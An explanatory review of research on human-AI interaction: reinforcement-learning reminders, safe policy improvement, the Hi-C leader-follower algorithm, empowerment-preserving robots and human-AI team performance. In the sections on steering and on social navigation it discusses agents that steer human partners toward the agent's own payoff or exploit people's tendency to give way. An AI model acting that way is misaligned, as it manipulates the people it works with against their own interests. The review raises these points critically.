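The context $c$ is the time and the weather. If a context is twice as common among recorded runs as in general, the fraction doubles the chance of a run. The urge to run, $u$, drops after a run and then recovers. The variable $m$ is how easily running comes to mind. It jumps to its maximum with each reminder, then loses 20% of its value at each step, so about half is left after three steps.

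After 100 simulated weeks, the agent was still sending all its reminders early in the week. By week 1,500 it spread them out, and by week 16,000 it sent almost all of them in good conditions and seemed to have learned to hold back after a run. It earned more reward than three agents that sent the same number of reminders at random or fixed times. The agent needed a simulator because 16,000 weeks is about 300 years.

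The researchers also tested when to introduce the weekly limit. An agent that trained without the limit for 15,000 weeks did much worse as soon as the limit applied. Two other agents had the limit from the start, one built into its policy and the other enforced by an environment that blocked extra reminders, and they ended up performing about equally well. Designers should therefore train an agent under the limits it will have in use, at least when a limit changes the best strategy as much as this one does.

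The experiment shows that the agent can find good moments to send reminders if real people resemble the psychological model used in the simulator. The simulator cannot show that reminders make people exercise. Simulated users respond to reminders because the model makes them respond, and the running data record when people ran but not how they reacted to messages.

### What happened with real users

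The trial enrolled 11 people who were not getting enough exercise, and 7 of them completed it. They used the app for three weeks without the agent's reminders and for one week with them. The agent kept its pre-trained policy throughout that week, so the trial did not test an agent that learns from its user.

The app sent 79 reminders, and users tapped 18 of them (23%). The abstract's figure, that 83.3% of reminders drew a reaction within 50 minutes, is a share of those 18. As a share of all reminders sent, it would be about 19%.

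The seven users exercised 20 times in four weeks. They exercised 6 times in the week with reminders, compared with an average of 4.7 times in the earlier weeks. Four of the six sessions came within five hours of a reminder, but this is weak evidence of an effect. Each user received about 11 reminders, and 11 five-hour windows could cover up to two-thirds of the app's 84 decision hours, so some of those sessions would have fallen within a window by chance. Wang and colleagues call for a larger study that compares adaptive with non-adaptive timing.

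*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* reports on one such trial, which randomised notifications from Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol. Notifications increased engagement in the short term, but according to the paper, too many could drive users away. Greater engagement with the app also does not necessarily mean that people drink less.

The seven users reveal more about what people want from such an agent. One tapped most of the reminders but never exercised, so an agent that learned from taps would have counted this person as its greatest success. Another exercised only once in the study, after a reminder, yet said that reminders at impossible moments felt "like giving up". The agent could not have detected that feeling from taps or exercise sessions.

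The weekly limit of 14 reminders did not suit everyone either. Three users wanted more, two wanted fewer and two were satisfied. Because there was no daily limit, the simulated agent could also use up its reminders at the start of the week, as it did at first. Still, the feasibility study showed that the app worked and that most users did not find it annoying.

### Improving on a policy that already works

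Hospitals cannot let an agent experiment on patients, but they have records of what doctors did and how patients fared. *Safe policy improvement* starts from such records and from the policy that produced them, and looks for a new policy that is very unlikely to be much worse. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition, here in simpler notation:

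$$\Pr\bigl(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge \rho(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \zeta\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

$\rho$ is the average return of a policy in the real environment, $\zeta$ is the loss the designer will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the permitted risk of a larger loss.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet Des Combes, 2019) describes a well-known way to meet the condition. The new policy copies the old one wherever there is too little data. Suppose doctors treated 200 similar patients, 120 with treatment A, 60 with B and 20 with C, and the method requires 50 cases of a treatment before changing how often it is given. The new policy must keep giving C to 10% of patients, but it can move the other 90% to whichever of A and B worked better.

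Van Hoof's group has begun to work on this. Watzman, a PhD student he supervises, wrote *Toward Iterative Safe Policy Improvement* for the Workshop on Safe AI, held in Amsterdam in August 2026. Van Hoof's University of Amsterdam news post, *Three workshop papers accepted*, lists Floris den Hengst and Thiago Dias Simão as co-authors, but not van Hoof himself. Simão gave an invited talk at the 2025 course. The workshop has no proceedings and limits original papers to four pages, so the paper is early work.

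An iterative approach would help in the hospital example. After 300 more patients, about 30 more would have received C, enough to reach the threshold for C to be reconsidered. But over ten rounds with $\delta = 0.05$ in each, the guaranteed confidence that every round went well can fall to 50%, and the tolerated losses can add up to $10\zeta$.

The guarantee also covers only what the reward measures. If the reward counted only survival, a new policy that prolonged life slightly but caused much more pain would pass. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) gives opioid prescription as an example of a decision that patients' preferences could guide, and notes that doctors struggle to share decisions with patients partly because preferences are hard to quantify.

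Learning from human feedback within safety limits is close to the subject of den Hengst's postdoctoral project with van Hoof. Den Hengst lists among his interests the tension between adaptivity and control, and how to specify goals and constraints. His publication list up to 2024 includes a paper on using medical guidelines in reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation, written with Frank van Harmelen and others. It includes none with van Hoof, so it is too early to judge what their collaboration has contributed.

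### Feedback from robots' human partners

The two PhD projects that van Hoof advertised in 2025 would take feedback from people who work with robots. Both are part of the Centre's programme and are so far known only as plans. The University of Amsterdam's *Publications* page for van Hoof lists no paper from either.

Van Hoof's (2025) *Open PhD position on interactive robot learning at VU* gives only the topic of the project with Kim Baraka, "interactive robot learning with flexible human input". Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *PhD on improving human-robot collaboration (HRC) using brain-computer interfaces* describes the plan for the project with Maryam Alimardani in more detail. A person would wear EEG sensors, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, while working with a robot. A program would detect the brain's response when the person notices the robot making an error,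 and the robot would use that response as feedback.

With EEG feedback, a person would not have to stop work to press a button or explain. But the signal would probably show only that something seemed wrong, not what the robot should have done, and the person might be mistaken. People also have much less control over an EEG signal than over a rating, so a robot could learn from reactions that its partner would rather have kept private.

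Researchers in the Centre have also built SHARPIE, a platform for experiments on such questions. It connects existing reinforcement learning software to a web page where people can take part, and it records what they do. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) cites the agenda and acknowledges the Centre's funding. Den Hengst, Baraka and Wang are among its authors, but van Hoof is not.

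The 2025 paper describes the software and three proposed experiments that would use it, but reports no experiments with participants. In the first, a person rewards an agent while it finds its way through a maze. In the second, an agent works out the possible trade-offs between collecting treasure and spending time under water, and a person chooses among them. In the third, villagers upstream and downstream of a dam agree with its operators on how much water to release.

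## Adapting to a partner with its own goals

The villagers and dam operators in SHARPIE's proposed experiment want different things, and either side can change its behaviour in response to the other. Adapting to such partners is much harder for a learning agent than adapting to a fixed environment, where it can try an action many times and average the results. If the partner is also learning, its behaviour changes, partly in response to the agent, so the agent's older results become outdated. For example, if a delivery robot always stops for people, they will learn to walk straight at it, and its data will correctly show that people never step aside, even though the robot's own behaviour caused this.

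A common simplification is to treat the partner as unknown but unchanging. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, do this in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game for two players. During training, each partner keeps the same policy for a whole episode. The agent watches the partner and picks one of several skills, which an extra reward keeps distinct. It did better than earlier methods at *ad hoc teamwork*, which means coordinating with partners it had never met, including real people. But the agent learns to recognise what kind of partner it has, which is different from predicting how that partner will change in response to it.

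### Leading a partner who responds

Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2023) address the harder case in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*. Van Hoof is the third of five authors. The Centre funded part of the work, which appeared at a multi-agent systems conference in 2024.

One agent, the leader, picks a strategy $x$, and the other, the follower, adapts its strategy $y$. Their payoffs are $f_1(x,y)$ and $f_2(x,y)$, and $r(x)$ is the follower's best response to $x$. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the follower plays $r(x)$ and the leader, anticipating this response, chooses the $x$ that maximises $f_1(x, r(x))$.

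Suppose the leader chooses $x$ and has payoff $2y - x^2$, while the follower chooses $y$ and has payoff $-(y-x)^2$. The follower does best by copying the leader, so $r(x) = x$. If each treats the other's choice as fixed, the leader chooses $x = 0$, the follower copies it, and both get 0. A leader that anticipates the copying maximises $2x - x^2$, so it chooses $x = 1$ and gets 1, while the follower still gets 0.

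To find this point by small steps, the leader needs the slope of its payoff with the follower's reaction included:

$$\frac{d}{dx} f_1(x, r(x)) = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}\, r'(x)$$

At $x = 0$ the first term is 0 and the second is $2 \times 1$, so the slope is 2. The difficult part is calculating $r'(x)$, the strength of the follower's reaction. Earlier methods used the second derivatives of $f_2$, so the leader had to know the follower's payoff function. That is feasible when one laboratory trains both agents, but not when the follower belongs to another company or is a person.

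Loftin and colleagues' method, Hi-C (short for "Hierarchical learning with Commitments"), estimates the slope from the follower's behaviour instead. The leader changes its strategy slightly, to $\tilde{x}_n = x_n + \delta_n \Delta_n$, where $\delta_n$ is the size of the change and $\Delta_n$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. It then plays $\tilde{x}_n$ for $k_n$ rounds while the follower adapts. The follower's last strategy in that period is $\tilde{y}_n$, and the leader updates with

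$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n \frac{f_1(\tilde{x}_n, \tilde{y}_n)}{\delta_n \Delta_n}$$

where $\alpha_n$ is the step size. (The full version allows for noise in the payoff and applies the update to each component of a longer strategy.) Nothing in the formula depends on $f_2$.

In the example, suppose $x = 0$ and the change is 0.1. If the leader moves up, the follower copies it to 0.1, the payoff is 0.19 and the estimated slope is $0.19/0.1 = 1.9$. If the leader moves down, the payoff is −0.21 and the estimate is 2.1. The two estimates average 2, the true slope.

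The method would not work without the wait. If the leader updated while the follower was still at 0, the payoff would be −0.01 in both directions and the estimates would average 0, so on average the leader would stay at $x = 0$, just as if it treated the follower as fixed.

The estimates are also noisy. At the best point, $x = 1$, either change gives a payoff of 0.99, so the estimates are 9.9 and −9.9. They average 0, the correct value, but each is far off, so the leader needs many small steps. Loftin and colleagues suggest subtracting a baseline from the payoff as an option. With a baseline of 1, the estimates would be −0.1 and 0.1.

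They prove that the leader's strategy converges, with probability 1, to points where the slope of $f_1(x, r(x))$ is zero. The main conditions are:

- For each leader strategy, the follower settles on one response, which varies smoothly with $x$.
- Both strategies stay within bounds, and the leader's payoff is smooth.
- $\alpha_n$ and $\delta_n$ shrink to zero, with $\sum \alpha_n = \infty$ and $\sum \alpha_n^2/\delta_n^2 < \infty$.
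- The follower's remaining distance from its settled response shrinks faster than $\delta_n$.

If the zero-slope points are also isolated and stable, the leader reaches a local Stackelberg solution, which is better than nearby strategies but not necessarily the best overall. The condition on the follower's distance determines how long the leader must wait. If the follower improves steadily towards a well-defined peak, $k_n$ only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$. But the leader needs a rough idea of how slow the follower might be, because a follower whose payoff is almost flat near the peak can look settled when it is not.

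The only experiment is a simulated market with two firms. Each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Over 32 runs, Hi-C converged to the Stackelberg equilibrium, where the leader earns about 300 and the follower about 150. If both firms took each other's output as given, they would each earn about 267, so the leader gains about 33 and the follower loses about 117. The simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because with the step sizes as printed, $\alpha_n^2/\delta_n^2$ grows with $n$, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

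Loftin and colleagues propose that the agents also learn which of them leads. Each agent keeps a number $w$, leads with probability $\sin^2(w)$ and otherwise follows. It holds its role for a set period, averages its payoff and adjusts $w$ by the same kind of trial. Both agents must share a timetable. There is no proof that the roles ever settle and no experiment on the procedure. In the market, both firms would rather lead, but if both produced the leader's quantity, both would earn nothing.

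### From the theorem to people

People often respond badly to their circumstances, but the proof only requires a follower who settles on the same response each time, even if that response is a habit or a mistake.

Stable goals are a stronger requirement. A person's goals may change over months of work with a machine, perhaps because of the machine, and $r(x)$ changes with them. Someone who notices that the leader is testing their reactions might also refuse to adapt until the leader gives way, a kind of bargaining that the theorem does not cover.

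The wait before each update is also long. In the two-firm market, Loftin and colleagues' formula gives 36 rounds before the first update and 64 before the hundredth, if the follower's output stays below 25 and its error relative to $\delta_n$ may shrink as slowly as $n^{-0.1}$. The total for 100 updates is more than 5,800 rounds. Few people would play that many, though a program can do so in seconds.

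Research on simpler kinds of help also suggests that an assistant needs a model of the particular person. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, study an assistant that can only make suggestions, which the user may reject. They show that suggesting the best action for the task can leave the user worse off than no help. This could happen if the user accepts the first step of a plan and then cannot carry out the rest. Their method estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what the user will do otherwise, though they tested it only in a toy environment. *When not to help* (2025) models an AI that always gives correct advice, which people may ignore, so the AI has to plan when to stay silent.

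Hi-C still needs a trial with people. SHARPIE would be an obvious platform for that trial. Oliehoek, who worked on Hi-C, also co-authored *Towards an Experimentation Platform for Hybrid Human-AI Sequential Decision-Making* (2025), a short paper on SHARPIE.

### Steering people or leaving them room

If Hi-C did work with people, it would steer them towards whatever raises the leader's payoff. In the copying example the follower loses nothing from this, but in the market it loses almost half its income. The algorithm treats the two cases alike because it never uses the follower's objective, $f_2$, which is also why followers can keep their goals private.

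Steering is not always objectionable. A good physiotherapist chooses exercises with the patient's likely reaction in mind, and Akata and colleagues want machines that challenge people's thinking. Steering seems compatible with serving a person if the leader's payoff reflects that person's goals and the person can see the steering and refuse it. The first condition would require the kind of preference learning described earlier. But Loftin and colleagues point out that agents with identical payoffs do not need a leader. Hi-C is useful mainly when goals differ, which is also when a person has the most reason to object to a machine that leads.

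The person could lead instead, which fits the agenda's aim of keeping machines from taking charge. The negotiation procedure does not guarantee this, because it assigns roles by the reward each agent receives, not by who should decide.

Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried something close to the opposite of steering. They trained a robot to move through a crowd while preserving people's *empowerment*, their ability to influence their own near future. Its formal definition is

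$$\varepsilon(z) = \max_\omega I(z'; u \mid z)$$

where $z$ is the person's situation, $u$ their action, $z'$ the situation that follows and $\omega$ a way of choosing actions. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the outcome reveals about the action. If someone can step in four directions and each leads to a different place, their empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If a robot and some walls block three of the directions, all three blocked steps leave the person standing still. Only two outcomes remain, and empowerment falls to 1 bit. The robot can preserve empowerment without knowing where the person wants to go.

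The robot's reward was a weighted sum of an estimate of people's empowerment (0.75) and a reward for reaching its own goal without collisions or uncomfortably close passes (0.25). Van der Heiden and colleagues compared this robot with SARL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, and with a robot that the simulated pedestrians could not see. Jerk, in the last column, is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a low value means smooth motion.

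| Robot | Robot's travel time (s) | People's travel time (s) | Distance to people (m) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| SARL | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Invisible to people | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

People took no longer with the empowerment robot than when they could not see a robot and so never moved out of its way. The SARL robot arrived 0.3 seconds sooner, but it slowed people by 1.6 seconds because it had learned that they would avoid it. This is the reverse of the delivery robot's problem, and a good example of an agent exploiting its partners' willingness to move aside.

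The pedestrians were simulated and followed a fixed avoidance rule. In a separate test, 30 people each controlled one pedestrian on a screen and rated the robots' social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot scored highest, but none of the participants encountered a physical robot.

An agent can also preserve someone's options without helping them. A lost visitor, for example, would probably prefer a robot that leads the way. This measure also covers only one step ahead. An agent that uses Hi-C could include the follower's empowerment in its own payoff, which might prevent some of the worse kinds of steering, though neither paper does this.

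### Supporting operators in control rooms

Van Hoof's more recent work on human partners is for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. It is part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to FHNW's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation (AI4REALNET)*. The same page lists the University of Amsterdam as a partner. The project plans six use cases, according to CORDIS's official description, *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*. They range from AI that assists an operator, through "co-learning", in which person and machine learn from each other, to autonomous AI under human supervision.

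Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) explain the thinking behind the project in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. The article is a research agenda with no new data. Van Hoof contributed to the ideas and the revision but not to the first draft. In one example, a power line is overloaded and the operator has to act before a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. An operator who trusts the AI too much may neglect a manual step that would have prevented a blackout, while one who trusts it too little gains nothing from it.

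Mussi and colleagues are wary of making people passive supervisors of an automated system, because vigilance drops quickly and unused skills fade. They suggest that the operator could act as a "director" who gives instructions to AI agents, which then divide up the work. In Hi-C's terms, the person leads and the agents follow. They concede that real examples of co-learning are still limited, and that there is limited evidence that a more transparent AI improves operators' performance.

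According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, the project has since upgraded three simulators and built a tool that shows operators the AI's recommendations. An agent trained by imitation also outperformed deep reinforcement learning baselines. The project has prepared 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for the evaluation as a whole, along with protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, but CORDIS gives no results from operators.

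Van Hoof's own part is at a similar stage. In *Postdoc postion*, van Hoof (2024) advertised a job with Oliehoek, funded by AI4REALNET and the Centre, on how reinforcement learning agents can "optimally support human decision making". In *Sebastiaan de Peuter to join our team as postdoc*, van Hoof (2025) announced the appointment of De Peuter, who had done a PhD under Samuel Kaski, another Hi-C author. In *Sebastiaan De Peuter*, De Peuter describes an interest in better models of human behaviour as well as better AI, which is roughly what Hi-C lacks. The University of Amsterdam's list of van Hoof's publications does not yet include a joint paper with De Peuter.

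### Do human–AI teams beat the better of the two?

The agenda assumes that people and machines can achieve more together than either could alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested a version of this assumption on 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

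Human–AI teams did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.23$). The second result varied greatly with which of them was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the team did better than either alone ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$).

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations and confidence scores, which many researchers had hoped would help people judge this, made no significant difference on average.

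The type of task also mattered. Working as a team lowered performance when the task was to choose between fixed options ($g = -0.27$). For open-ended work such as writing, the estimated effect was positive ($g = 0.19$) but not significantly different from zero.

These results are a serious problem for designs in which an AI recommends and a person decides, as in more than 95% of the systems. AI has also improved greatly since mid-2023, so it is now the stronger partner in more tasks, and teams did worst when the AI was stronger. But the analysis covered only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone. It therefore left out goals that neither can reach alone, which are the agenda's main focus.

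Later studies report more encouraging results for a different way of combining judgements. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two make different errors, which partly cancel out.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks ties, and it finds that such independent aggregation improves accuracy. If each person is right with probability $p_H$, the AI with probability $p_{AI}$, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

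$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, this procedure gives 82.6% accuracy, better than the AI alone. An adviser can match that only if the person is good at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted 60% of the correct advice when they were wrong, and 30% of the wrong advice when they were right, would reach only 80.2%. With the hotel-review figures, however, the procedure would reach about 66%, below the AI's 73%. It is also limited in practice because people and machines often fail on the same hard cases.

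It also gains its advantage by having the person and the machine work separately until both have decided. This is very different from the agenda's picture of partners who negotiate and learn from each other. The approach would also be hard to use in a control room when there are only minutes to act and no second operator is free.

For control rooms, the comparison with people alone may be more relevant. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and by that measure AI help usually improves performance. They also recommend giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like this. Their average result was positive ($g = 0.22$), but with four effect sizes it could easily be chance. An operator who directs AI agents would divide the work in much the same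 way, so a trial of that role in AI4REALNET's simulators would be more useful than another test of whether people take advice.
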